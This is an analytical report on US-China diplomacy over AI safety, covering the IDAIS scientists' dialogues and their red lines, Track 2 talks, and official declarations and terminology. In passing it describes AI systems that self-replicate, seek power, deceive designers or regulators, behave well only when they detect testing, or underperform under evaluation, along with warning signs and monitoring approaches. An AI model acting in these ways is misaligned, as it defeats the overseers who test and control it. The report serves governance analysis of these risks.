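Bessent said that rivalry over AI would not affect the Shenzhen understanding, and that the rule about major operations has "nothing to do with competition". The meetings in Lima and Shenzhen give this some support. In Lima, Xi criticized American export controls in his opening remarks and Biden defended them, but they still agreed on the nuclear sentence. In Shenzhen, the presidents met three days after the US Commerce Department moved to further restrict China's access to advanced AI chips. In Geneva, by contrast, the dispute over chips dominated the meeting. A pledge about human command is easier to separate from that dispute because it doesn't require either country to give up weapons, chips or models.

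Beyond that, whether Bessent is right depends on which of his three descriptions is accurate. If humans need only take part in launching a major operation, the rule would have almost no military downside, because governments plan such operations for days or months and human approval would add no significant delay. If humans must take part in every military decision that AI makes, a military that follows the rule could lose battles. A ship that waits for an officer's approval would be at a disadvantage against one that does not, so each navy would have a strong incentive to cheat or to define its systems so that the rule does not cover them. In the same interview, Bessent said that American laboratories must keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. Cyber defence is one of the areas where waiting for a human could do the most harm.

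The nuclear pledge is less vulnerable to this pressure, at least for a country whose missile submarines can survive a first strike, because its leaders can wait and check. Leaders who thought an attack could destroy their forces within minutes would be less able to wait. They might come to see the human decision as a delay their rival was counting on, even if they fully trusted their own machines.

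## Unofficial dialogues among scientists and policy experts

Seven months before the American and Chinese delegations failed to address each other's concerns in Geneva, scientists from both countries agreed that AI might escape human control. They later agreed on far more than their governments have, including which abilities no AI system should have and what share of research money developers should spend on safety. Policy experts, many of them former officials, had held separate talks about AI and national security since 2019. None of these people could commit a government to anything, but their talks matter because they are evidence of what informed people in each country fear and because officials may have taken ideas from them.

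### From Ditchley to Beijing

The computer scientists Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell, Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin founded the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS). Bengio works in Montreal and Russell in Berkeley, while Yao and Zhang, a former president of the search company Baidu, are at Tsinghua University in Beijing. They held the first meeting in October 2023 at Ditchley Park, near Oxford, and published its statement the day before the Bletchley summit opened. CHAI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023) gives the statement's text and lists its 19 signatories. CHAI is Russell's research centre and was a partner in the meeting. Four of the signatories worked at Chinese institutions, and most of the others were academics in North America and Britain.

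The signatories treated misuse as the nearer danger, because AI might soon help terrorists with weapons of mass destruction. They also warned of a "serious risk" that future systems would escape human control altogether. They added, without elaborating, that "even aligned AI systems could destabilize or disempower existing institutions".

They asked governments to register every model above a certain capability level, require independent audits and define red lines. Operators would have to immediately shut down any system that crossed a red line, along with all its copies. They also wanted leading developers to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety. Shutting down every copy requires finding them all, which may be possible for a model that runs only in its developer's data centres, but not for an open-weight model that thousands of people in both countries have downloaded.

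The scientists met for the second time in Beijing on 10–11 March 2024 and specified the red lines they had left undefined at Ditchley. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, joined them, as did some Chinese participants with more direct influence than most professors have. The organisers' website, *International Dialogues on AI Safety*, lists among the signatories Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, Zhang Peng, the chief executive of the AI company Zhipu, and Li Hang, the head of research at ByteDance, which developed TikTok.

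### The five red lines

The table paraphrases the red lines in IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024). The scientists did not sort them by type of danger, so the last column is an interpretation.

| Red line | What the scientists wanted to rule out | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous replication or improvement | A system that can copy or improve itself, or create one at least as capable, without human approval and help | Loss of control |
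| Power seeking | A system that acts to increase its own power and influence "unduly" | Loss of control |
| Assisting weapon development | A system that substantially helps people design weapons of mass destruction, or that breaks the biological or chemical weapons convention | Misuse |
| Cyberattacks | A system that can, on its own, carry out attacks causing serious financial loss or similar harm | Both |
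| Deception | A system that can consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it might cross another red line | Loss of control |

If AI reliably obeyed its owners, the red lines on replication, power seeking and deception would lose most, but not all, of their purpose. For example, an obedient model would not deceive its designers, but it might deceive a regulator if its designers told it to.

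The line on cyberattacks is the hardest to classify. "Autonomously" suggests a system that attacks without anyone wanting it to, but a criminal or an army might want a system that attacks on its own. Read literally, the line also forbids both governments from building AI that can break into the other's networks by itself. Neither government has shown any sign of accepting that kind of disarmament. The test of Kimi K3 and the Hugging Face breach also showed that models have at least come close to crossing the line.

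The lines on replication, cyberattacks and deception restrict a system's abilities, while those on power seeking and weapons restrict its actions. A regulator can test for an ability before a model is released, but many dangerous abilities are also useful. A model that can find holes in a bank's software can help the bank fix them, so a ban on that ability would also prevent its use for defence.

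To enforce the lines, the scientists proposed that each country register large models and training runs, and that countries whose rules fell short of a global standard lose access to global markets. An international audit would decide which countries fell short. Developers would bear the burden of proving that their systems would not cross a line. This regime would be strict even between allies, and it would require the United States and China each to let auditors it did not control judge its most valuable companies.

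### Institutions in Venice, deception in Shanghai

The third meeting took place in Venice in September 2024, co-hosted by the Berggruen Institute, an American think tank. Former Irish president Mary Robinson, Sam Bowman of Anthropic, and Zhipu's chief scientist, Tang Jie, signed IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024). In it, the scientists moved on from what AI must never do to what governments should build.

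First, they wanted national safety authorities to register models, report incidents to one another and agree in advance on what to do in an emergency. Second, they wanted early-warning thresholds, set at capability levels below the Beijing red lines. A model below the threshold would need only light testing. The developer of a model above it would have to submit a safety case, a quantitative argument strong enough to convince other scientists that the design is safe. States could require independent experts to approve the safety case before training continued. Third, they wanted research on verification, so that one country could check another's claims about its AI without seeing its secrets.

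The scientists also asked states to "carve out" AI safety as an area for cooperation, separate from their competition over capabilities. American officials had tried this in Geneva four months earlier by refusing to discuss chips, but it hadn't worked. The Venice statement gives a good reason for the separation but doesn't explain how to achieve it when one side regards the competition as the main grievance.

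The fourth meeting took place in Shanghai in July 2025, in partnership with the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute and the Shanghai AI Laboratory. Hinton, Bengio, Yao and Fu signed again, joined by new signatories including Dan Hendrycks, who directs the US Center for AI Safety and advises Elon Musk's xAI, and Zhu Yibo, a co-founder of the Chinese developer Stepfun. Earlier statements had placed the risks largely in the future, according to *Special Edition* (2025), a newsletter from Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy whose chief executive also signed. This time the scientists wrote that some existing systems "already demonstrate the capability and propensity to undermine their creators' safety and control efforts".

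The Shanghai statement focuses more on loss of control than any of the others. It concerns AI that deceives people and escapes their control, and it makes three demands in response: developers should prove their systems safe before and after release, countries should commit to red lines that others can verify, and researchers should look for ways to make AI safe by design instead of adding safeguards later.

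Two of the older demands had changed by then. The red lines now covered behaviour ("actions AI must never take", in the organisers' summary), whereas most of the Beijing red lines had covered abilities. Companies can accept limits on behaviour more easily, because they may keep a powerful model as long as it behaves. But compliance is harder to check, since a model that recognises a test may behave well only during the test. The demand for funding had also softened. At Ditchley and again in Beijing, the scientists asked for at least a third of research budgets. In Venice they asked for funds that would grow to a "significant fraction" of global spending on AI research. Concordia AI's list of the three Shanghai demands does not include a specific share.

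### The turn to misuse in London

The fifth meeting, at the Royal Society in London on 17–19 April 2026, produced a declaration almost entirely about non-state actors, from criminal gangs to lone individuals, who might use AI for cyberattacks or biological weapons. Loss of control comes up only in the closing paragraphs, as one of the "broader set of risks ahead". Tsinghua IIIS's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) names all four founders among the signatories. The full text is in Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026), whose title is about preventing large-scale harm to society from AI-driven attacks.

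The scientists predicted that within a year, people with minimal resources would have some of the cyberattack capabilities that only states had possessed. They wanted governments and developers to set thresholds for dangerous cyber capabilities. Models that reached a threshold would need testing before release, and perhaps a delay, under a legal agreement and not just a voluntary promise. Trusted defenders would get early access so they could repair weak systems first. For biology, the scientists recommended mandatory screening of synthetic DNA orders and keeping the most dangerous knowledge out of training data. They said the United States and China "in particular" had a special responsibility for coordination. The declaration's English text calls for states to "commit to prevention efforts", while the official Chinese translation calls for them to commit to working together on prevention.

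The scientists who based their Shanghai statement on loss of control wrote another nine months later. Hardly any of the later statement would change if AI reliably obeyed its owners.

The signatories said that the potential for harm was "currently most acute in the cyber domain", and models had become much better at hacking. There may also have been a political reason, though the signatories did not give one. The Beijing line on cyberattacks would have bound governments, whereas the London declaration makes the much easier request that governments stop abilities they already have from reaching anyone else. The scientists still presented the trouble in cyber defence as a warning about loss of control, and as a reason to prepare before an ability appears.

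### What rivals can share without losing ground

*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* contains the most careful explanation of why two countries racing to build the same technology should share any of their research with each other. More than 100 people from 11 countries discussed a draft at a conference in Singapore in April 2025. The committee that wrote the draft included Bengio, Russell, Zhang and Xue Lan, a Tsinghua dean who had signed the Beijing and Venice statements.

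Tegmark, Mindermann and colleagues (2025), in *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, look for "areas of mutual interest", meaning knowledge that a developer would want its competitors to have. Some safety research gives its holder very little competitive advantage, so a developer loses little by sharing it. The developer also gains if a competitor uses the research, because an accident or a terrorist attack involving one company's model harms the others. They give the example of Boeing and Airbus, which compete for orders but share safety information and work on common standards.

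Risk thresholds are the first example they give in AI. Suppose an American laboratory decides that a model is too dangerous to release if it can substantially help someone plan a cyberattack, and works out which test results would show this. A Chinese laboratory that learned the threshold would know when not to release a model, but would be no closer to building one. The same is true of some methods for evaluating risk and verifying claims.

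Xue Lan made the comparison more briefly when the document came out, telling Euronews (2025) that rival governments "don't want nuclear blow-ups in opposing countries". The nuclear comparison also extends the shared-interest argument, which seems to depend on harm physically crossing borders, to local disasters. The London signatories pointed out that Chernobyl devastated the nuclear industry worldwide, including in places the fallout never reached. An AI disaster in Shenzhen could likewise make customers lose trust in companies in California. Developers therefore share an interest in avoiding even a local disaster, although a government that expected to gain militarily from its rival's disaster might not care much.

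The claim that sharing does little competitive harm is less secure. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) repeats it, stating that agreeing on research priorities and sharing much of what researchers learn serves everyone "at little to no competitive cost". But it also describes doubts about the reliability and security of AI agents as a leading obstacle to their adoption. If so, a company that shares a method for making agents reliable helps its competitors sell more agents. The same method would also be useful to an army. The claim holds up well for thresholds and tests that reveal whether a system is dangerous, but less well for techniques that make a system do what its owner wants. The paper partly allows for this by excluding "sensitive intellectual property".

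The 2026 edition has contributors from 13 countries, including employees of Alibaba, Huawei, ByteDance, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, all writing in a personal capacity. It gives misuse more weight than the first edition did. It also gives research on how societies can withstand attacks and accidents its own main section, because incidents have shown that prevention alone is not enough. The first edition treated that research as one part of control. Loss of control remains prominent, however, whereas it had faded from the London declaration. Casper and Mindermann report that models which undermine human control are now a major practical problem for safety testing. Developers also increasingly use AI to oversee other AI, so their staff may struggle to tell whether the oversight works. Casper and Mindermann want tests that still work when a model detects that it is being tested, and ways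 to check the AI overseers.

Such tests would probably pass the Boeing and Airbus standard. At a Brookings Institution event in October 2026, Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment similarly proposed that American and Chinese specialists compare how they evaluate loss-of-control risks and how they test systems that behave differently under observation, according to China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026). Neither side would have to promise restraint in return. "How do you actually build sandboxes that are actually going to constrain these models?" he asked, referring to the closed environments in which developers test AI.

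### Fourteen rounds between Brookings and Tsinghua

The policy experts' main channel is older than the scientists'. Brookings, a Washington think tank, and Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy began a Track 2 dialogue on AI and national security in October 2019 and had held 14 rounds by June 2026. According to Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue* (2024), the teams met in neutral countries with funding from two private foundations, Minderoo and the Berggruen Institute. Berggruen later co-hosted the scientists in Venice. A former US under secretary of defense for policy has led the American side in recent years, according to Brookings (2025). Some unofficial American–Chinese meetings have included simulations and tabletop exercises, in which participants act out a crisis, according to *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) from ITU, the United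 Nations agency for telecommunications.

The Brookings and Tsinghua teams have also produced three reports on terminology, which causes real confusion. The Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security", so a Chinese promise of AI *anquan* might concern models going rogue, hackers stealing models or models producing politically unwelcome text. Singer, for example, took a safety pledge by Chinese AI companies as evidence of a "surprising consensus" with American developers on preventing catastrophe. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) is more cautious about how far the agreement goes.

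R. David Edelman of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, a former US official, has taken part in the dialogue for seven years. In Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026), a podcast recorded at a UN conference, he said that it takes place in a context "not of mutual trust, but of mutual interest". He named two interests, keeping AI-enabled biological weapons and hacking tools away from non-state actors and preventing the two countries from "sleepwalking" into a conflict. He did not mention AI escaping human control. He was struck that people in Beijing now admit the technology is moving faster than their government can follow, a complaint he had heard for years in Washington.

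His host, Ryan Hass, who handled China policy in the Obama White House, called the official Geneva talks of 2024 "shambolic" and "diplomatically unprepared", because the two sides had arrived with different expectations. Those mismatched expectations explain the failure more simply than Chinese indifference or suspicion does. They also suggest a weakness in the unofficial channel, since experts from the two countries had been talking for more than four years and neither government yet knew what the other wanted to discuss.

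On the Chinese side, loss of control comes up more often but is not the top priority. In *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026), Xiao Qian, the Tsinghua centre's deputy director, lists it among the subjects that unofficial dialogues have covered, but she singles out cyberattacks and biology for particular attention. She also warns that as AI systems become more autonomous, a government may be unable to tell whether a rival's system has malfunctioned or the rival has attacked. She wants channels for communicating about major incidents, expert exchanges on safety testing, and an American policy that does not treat every part of AI as a contest.

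Her colleague Sun Chenghao lists loss of control first among the technical risks the two countries share, alongside models that make things up and models nobody can interpret. He hopes that focusing on common risks could turn them from competitors into "co-risk bearers". He is more careful on military matters, where he thinks a complete ban on AI in nuclear command systems is unrealistic and would begin with shared red lines. He also suggests extending the Lima principle of human control to other strategic weapons, after participants in Track 2 meetings have worked out the definitions.

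### Two visits to Beijing

Three Americans, Steven Kelly, Mark Beall and Karson Elmgren, arrived in Shanghai on 22 April 2026 to talk about loss of control over AI, three days after the scientists in London had put misuse at the top of their list. Beall, who once directed AI strategy at the Pentagon's AI centre, drew on Western and Confucian philosophy to argue for restraint. Elmgren, a China specialist who previously worked at OpenAI, explained how developers could govern AI from within by monitoring it in layers, studying its internal workings and using other AI to help with oversight. Kelly, a retired FBI agent who served twice on the National Security Council staff, presented a method called indications and warning.

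Intelligence agencies anticipate attacks by deciding in advance what signs they would expect to see before an invasion, such as cancelled leave or fuel moving towards a border, and then watching for them. Kelly's institute has adapted this method to loss of control over AI. The signs might include a model that tries to copy itself to outside computers or that performs worse when it detects that it is being tested. The method suits cooperation between rivals because they can agree on a list of warning signs without revealing how their own models work.

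Kelly and colleagues concluded that there is a basis for structured dialogue and described common cause with China on such risks as "a strategic choice", not a concession. They wrote that they had listened carefully to their Chinese counterparts, but they did not report what any of them said. Their account is good evidence that Americans with government experience take loss of control seriously enough to travel to China to discuss it, but much weaker evidence that the people they met shared that concern.

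The Track 1.5 meeting in Beijing on 25 August 2026 involved people closer to government, but the public record suggests it focused less on AI's dangers. MLex's *China-US Track 1.5 dialogue explores AI, trade cooperation* (2026) reports that Chinese government agencies, local authorities and think tanks met American participants, including the Asia Society, for the third session of a dialogue that began in 2023. The agenda covered political trust, trade, and collaboration in AI and other technologies. It presented AI as an opportunity, much as China's account of the Woodside summit did. The announcement does not mention AI's risks or report what either side said about AI.

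### Traces in official texts

It is much easier to find ideas that appear first in an unofficial statement and later in an official one than to show that one led to the other. The clearest documented link is to an international body, the ITU, whose 2025 governance report cites both the Ditchley statement and the Beijing red lines. These citations do not create any commitments.

There is good circumstantial evidence that the dialogues influenced the Shanghai AI Laboratory. In July 2025 it published a framework for managing severe AI risks, with red lines and early-warning indicators for self-replication, deception, uncontrolled AI research by AI, cyberattacks, and biological and chemical risks. These match most of the Beijing red lines, and the early-warning indicators resemble those proposed in Venice. The participants also overlap. The laboratory, which wrote the framework with Concordia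 AI, helped host the Shanghai dialogue that same month. Its director, Zhou Bowen, had first suggested red lines and yellow warning lines at a conference in 2024, a few months after the Beijing meeting. But Western developers had published similar frameworks by then, and he could have taken the idea from them. The framework is also guidance for developers, not government policy.

Whether and how these dialogues influence Beijing's policy is mostly conjecture. Chinese officials met the scientists at both the Beijing and the Shanghai dialogues. *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*, the organisers' account of the 2024 meeting, reports that officials "expressed enthusiasm" for the red lines after a discussion of existential risk. Two months later, the Chinese delegation in Geneva reportedly dismissed such worries. The enthusiastic officials may only have been polite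 to famous guests, or they may not have been the ones who went to Geneva. In July 2025 Hinton met Chen Jining, the Communist Party secretary of Shanghai and a member of the 24-person Politburo, but Concordia AI notes that the official summary does not specify which risks they discussed.

Some similarities have other explanations. The Global AI Governance Action Plan, which the organisers of Shanghai's annual AI conference released in July 2025, calls for emergency response, shared information about threats and safety tests that countries mutually recognise. The Venice signatories had asked for much the same ten months earlier, but so had many other people. A year after the plan's release, the chair of the 2026 conference called for AI that "always remains under human control" and warned about malicious use and threats to critical infrastructure, according to Jiemian's *Chair's Statement of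 the 2026 World Artificial Intelligence Conference* (2026). This resembles the London dialogue's language, but China's language about control is older than the dialogues. In July 2023, three months before the first dialogue, China's UN ambassador, Zhang Jun, told the Security Council that humans must be able to press a "stop button", in a speech cited in MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026).

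Chinese leaders also have their own advisers. Zheng Nanning, an engineer who briefed the Politburo on AI in April 2025, publicly warned in July 2025 that AI in charge of its own training could "exceed the boundaries of human forecasts and control". He had not signed any of the IDAIS statements. It is not publicly known whether he told the Politburo the same thing.

The strongest apparent links between the dialogues and government policy involve two agreements from 2026, but nobody involved has publicly traced either one to a Track 2 meeting. The first agreement was on an incident channel. The Venice signatories had asked states to report incidents to each other, and in July 2025 Concordia AI, the Carnegie Endowment, Tsinghua and others held a workshop on early warning and crisis coordination. In 2026 Xiao called for an incident channel between the two governments, and they agreed on one in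 September. The second agreement extended the Lima principle beyond nuclear weapons, which Sun proposed in June and Bessent announced in November. The order of events fits in both cases, and the experts may have helped by making the ideas familiar. But governments have set up hotlines since the Cold War without prompting from AI researchers, and Edelman did not claim either agreement as a success on the podcast, despite having every reason to.

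Influence may also have run the other way. According to Concordia AI, Bessent said in May 2026 that the official talks would aim to stop powerful models from spreading "to non-state actors". The scientists in London had used the same framing a month earlier, and Edelman used it in July. The experts may have persuaded the officials, or noticed what officials were ready to hear, or everyone may have been looking at the same new hacking tools.

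### Who signs, and for whom

The IDAIS signatories selected themselves or were selected by friends, so their agreement reveals little about how many Chinese or American scientists share their fears. People who think AI will never escape human control have little reason to attend a three-day meeting about it. Yann LeCun, who shared a Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio and has long dismissed such fears, does not appear on IDAIS's lists for the first four meetings. Several signatories also lead safety research groups that would benefit if developers spent a third of their budgets on safety. None of this makes the signatories wrong, but it weakens arguments that rest on agreement among leading scientists.

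An American professor can sign almost anything without asking the government, but a Chinese professor who signs a statement about existential risk in Beijing the day before meeting senior officials has presumably made sure that nobody important objects. The Financial Times, in a report that Slashdot's *Chinese and Western Scientists Identify 'Red Lines' on AI Risks* reproduces, called the officials' presence a sign of "tacit official endorsement". Two of the Shanghai signatories work at the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state research institute that advises on AI policy and standards. Their signatures don't bind the Chinese government either, but they suggest that it tolerates the subject.

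Beijing may, however, tolerate these dialogues for reasons other than fear of losing control over AI. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) examined why Beijing supports the China AI Safety and Development Association, a group of institutions that represents the country in international safety work. It concluded that Beijing probably wanted mainly to take part in global discussions, and that China's leaders cared more immediately about innovation and growth. The same motive could explain why they welcomed Hinton and Bengio.

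Defenders of unofficial talks do not claim that the talks bind anyone, and Edelman sees this as their advantage, because experts can explore an idea while governments keep "total deniability". He says officials are too busy for 100-hour dialogues or 50-page studies and depend on outsiders for them. *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, published in the Berggruen Institute's magazine Noema, draws a parallel with the Pugwash conferences, which brought Western and Soviet scientists together from 1957. According to the article, the conferences contributed to the test ban and other arms treaties. The institute has a stake in the comparison, since it paid for one AI dialogue and co-hosted another. Still, Pugwash participants could not bind their states either. The first of those treaties came six years after they first met, so on the same timetable IDAIS could not be called a failure before 2029.

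AI may not allow that much time, and Chinese experts depend heavily on permission from above. Kyle Chan of Brookings, which runs the oldest of these channels, argued in October 2026 that official talks matter most because they give people in China a "green light from the top" to engage. If he is right, the unofficial dialogues depend on the official one at least as much as it depends on them.

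## What the two governments have said and signed about control of AI

The clearest warning about losing control of AI that both governments have signed is also one of the oldest. On 1 November 2023, at Bletchley Park in England, 28 countries and the European Union warned of "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", which they thought could cause catastrophic harm. The two governments have since moved in opposite directions. American officials had just included the danger in an executive order, but the next president revoked the order. Chinese officials at first used general phrases about control and later described AI that escapes it in fairly detailed terms.

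### From Bletchley to Shanghai

The Bletchley signatories named misuse and problems of control as two sources of risk from frontier models. They agreed to study these risks jointly but did not commit to any limits. The wording on control refers to misalignment, a risk that would not arise if AI reliably obeyed its owners. The later multilateral texts that both governments backed are less explicit.

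| Date | Text | United States | China | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | Bletchley Declaration | Signed | Signed | Misuse and "unintended issues of control" |
| March 2024 | UN resolution on safe, secure and trustworthy AI | Led | Co-sponsored | Civilian AI, including human oversight of automated decisions |
| May 2024 | Seoul ministerial statement | Signed | Did not sign | Models that could evade human oversight |
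| July 2024 | UN resolution on capacity-building | Co-sponsored | Led | Help for developing countries |
| February 2025 | Paris summit statement | Declined | Signed | Inclusive and sustainable AI |
| February 2026 | New Delhi summit declaration | Endorsed | Endorsed | Secure and trustworthy AI, in general terms |

A week after the Geneva talks, ministers meeting in Seoul described models that might deceive people or copy themselves without permission, which is more specific than anything in the Bletchley text. China did not sign the Seoul text. That is consistent with what American officials said about its delegation in Geneva, but its reasons may have been unrelated to the content.

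China signed the Paris summit's statement and the United States refused. Vice President JD Vance told the summit that the AI future would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety". But the statement does not discuss AI escaping human control, so neither government was endorsing or rejecting a warning about that danger. In New Delhi a year later, both governments accepted a declaration so vague that almost any government could accept it. The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told that summit that the United States totally rejected global governance of AI.

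The two governments can easily support each other's texts when little is at stake, as they did with the two UN resolutions of 2024. "Human oversight" in the American resolution means, for instance, that a person can review a computer's decision to refuse someone a loan, which is a very different problem from an AI system that nobody can switch off.

In 2026 each government also joined a group without the other. Premier Li Qiang had proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2025, according to Geopolitechs (2025), and 29 countries signed the founding agreement in Shanghai a year later. DW lists Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela among them, along with 12 Asian and 10 African countries. Most of Xi Jinping's promises in connection with the organisation concerned access to AI. He offered developing countries 5,000 training places over five years and an AI weather-warning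 system for 30 of them. One founding member, Pakistan, told the UN Security Council in September that safety measures must not become "instruments of denial of technology". Members with that priority are unlikely to use the organisation to restrict dangerous models.

In November, days before the Shenzhen summit, reporters asked China's foreign ministry about a declaration on AI by the United States and nine other countries. Spokesperson Mao Ning replied that nobody should draw ideological lines in AI or form closed and exclusive circles, Yicai reported. She objected to the membership but did not comment on whether the ten countries were right about any danger.

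### Washington: from a reporting rule to "Our guardrail is the DOJ!"

The Biden administration treated loss of control as a matter for regulation. Two days before the Bletchley summit opened, Biden signed an executive order requiring developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests to the government. The order listed evading human control through deception among the dangerous abilities. Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office.

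His administration did not drop the subject entirely. America's AI Action Plan, which the White House published in July 2025, concedes that researchers often cannot explain why a model produced a particular output. It assigns DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, to lead a programme on understanding models' inner workings, on "AI control systems" and on resistance to attack. The stated reason is that unpredictable models are hard to use in defence and other work where lives are at stake. The aim was to let the United States use AI more, including in its armed forces. This gives the United States a real reason to solve the control problem, but not one it shares with China, because controllable AI would make the American military stronger. The plan also tells officials to counter Chinese influence in international bodies.

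In June 2026 the US administration issued an executive order and a presidential memorandum on AI security. Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, says they address cybersecurity, critical infrastructure, national security, military applications and malicious use, and promote the evaluation of frontier models. Such evaluations could detect a model that resists control as well as one that helps hackers, but most of these concerns would exist even if AI always obeyed its operators.

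Trump's own remarks in 2026 were mostly about winning and about staying free of regulation:

- On 23 July he said of the AI race, according to Asia Times (2026), "Whoever wins that race is probably going to win."
- On 22 September he told the UN General Assembly that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI.
- On 24 September, before meeting Xi at the White House, he wrote that he wanted to leave the technology "exactly where it is", and added: "Our guardrail is the DOJ!" (The DOJ is the Department of Justice.)
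- On 19 November in Shenzhen he again opposed global rules, but EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that he also said AI had harmful elements that people must manage carefully.

The remark about the Department of Justice suggests that he had in mind harm caused by people and companies, since prosecutors can deter a fraudster or a careless company but not a model that has copied itself to computers abroad. In the same post he claimed that leaving AI alone was "China's position also". A few hours later Xi, standing beside him, said that the two countries had a responsibility to keep AI development "always under human control". Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, noted that the administration's public posture did not fully match its private diplomacy, since the Treasury Secretary had just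 proposed that the two governments notify each other of AI incidents.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has usually been more specific than the president. In May he wanted to keep powerful models from non-state actors, in September he proposed notices about AI incidents that affect national security, and in November he described the understanding on military decisions. The last two would be useful against runaway AI, but Bessent did not give that as his reason. The best evidence that he worries about it is second-hand, from the newspaper profile that described the administration's watch for "runaway systems". ChinaFile's *Are There Any Good Ideas for AI Governance?* suggests that American officials moved towards talks with China because of Mythos, an Anthropic model with strong hacking skills. If so, they were more worried about people misusing AI than about AI escaping human control.

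### Beijing: from "controllable" to "loss of control"

China called for AI to remain always under human control well before Xi's 2026 speeches, in the Global AI Governance Initiative it published in October 2023, two weeks before the Bletchley summit. In April 2025 Xi told the Politburo, the Communist Party's top leadership body, that AI brought unprecedented risks as well as opportunities. He asked for systems of monitoring, early warning and emergency response to keep it "safe, reliable and controllable", but neither his remarks nor the initiative described how people might lose control.

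The *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2025), which China proposed to other countries in July of that year, is no more specific. Its 13 points mention "controllability" only as one good quality among several, next to fairness and reliability. The plan never mentions loss of control and omits even the older phrase about human control. It does include a call for countries to "reduce and remove technology barriers", a familiar Chinese complaint about American policy.

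Seven weeks later, on 15 September 2025, a Chinese technical committee published the AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, which warns that AI might make a sudden leap in intelligence. It could then "autonomously acquire external resources, replicate itself, and develop self-awareness", seek power and end up "competing with humanity for control". Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025) reproduces the passage in Chinese and English. As countermeasures, the framework proposes that humans keep the final decision at critical stages and that developers build in circuit breakers and "one-click control" for extreme situations.

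Replication and power seeking are also among the red lines that scientists had drawn in Beijing in 2024. Self-awareness is a stranger choice, because the coin-collecting agent that went to the wrong spot was not aware of anything, and a model could copy itself to an outside server without being conscious. An official who expected loss of control to begin with a machine becoming conscious might conclude that today's systems are safe.

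The first version of the framework, from September 2024, also mentioned AI that becomes self-aware and escapes human control, as Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* points out. Only four months earlier, Chinese officials in Geneva had reportedly treated runaway AI as an academic worry. The internet regulator that guided the framework may have seen the matter differently from the diplomats who ran the Geneva delegation. That seems more likely than a quick change of views, because a document of this kind takes months to draft.

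Xi raised the subject himself in 2026. Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies writes in DigiChina's *Forum* that he warned about loss of control over future technologies in general at a Politburo session in January. On 17 July, at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, he applied the term to AI, for the first time that she knows of. Xiaomeng Lu of Eurasia Group, a consultancy, noticed that he also discussed the risks prominently, whereas leaders' speeches had usually mentioned them near the end or in a brief list.

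According to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *President Xi Jinping Attends the Opening Ceremony* (2026), Xi called for AI to remain under human control and, in the next sentence, asked countries to "jointly oppose overstretching the national security concept". Ng and Chan (2026), in *China's Xi calls for more global efforts to guide AI*, reported the second point as a criticism of American curbs on sharing technology. In Geneva, China had raised this grievance instead of discussing control, but by 2026 Xi was raising both together.

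### Four Chinese terms

English versions of these texts can make the two governments seem to agree more than they do, and occasionally less.

| Chinese | Usual English | What else it can mean |
|---|---|---|
| 安全 (*anquan*) | Safety, or security | Protection of the state and the Party |
| 可控 (*kekong*) | Controllable | Content that obeys political rules; technology that does not depend on foreign suppliers |
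| 失控 (*shikong*) | Loss of control | Weapons knowledge that reaches terrorists |
| 始终处于人类控制之下 | Always under human control | People keep their judgement and authority in an economy full of AI |

The Chinese word *anquan* can mean either "safety" or "security", so translators have to choose each time it appears. In his July speech, *Working Together to Build a Just and Equitable Global Artificial Intelligence Governance* (Xi, 2026), Xi asked how to guarantee *anquan* when algorithms take part in decisions. The foreign ministry's English translation uses "security", while the Sinocism newsletter's uses "safety". To an English reader, "security" suggests hackers and spies, while "safety" suggests accidents.

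The word *anquan* can also cover censorship. China Media Project examined the *anquan* standards for generative AI that China's internet regulator released in March 2025. They require developers to test a model with at least 2,000 questions covering 31 risks. The first risks listed are violations of "core socialist values", such as undermining national unity. Sample questions marketed as a supplement to the standards treat efforts to preserve Uyghur culture as a risk of this kind. Ten of the 17 companies that had made a public pledge on AI safety a few months earlier contributed to the standards. A promise of safety from one of these companies may therefore partly mean that its model will not discuss subjects such as democracy in Taiwan.

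*Kekong* has a similar range of meanings. Arcesati lists political control, cybersecurity and a preference for domestic technology among them. Framework 2.0 uses the word when it tells developers to filter outputs to guarantee the "controllability, compliance, and safety of generated content". A chatbot that always follows the official line is controllable in this sense, even if nobody understands how it works internally.

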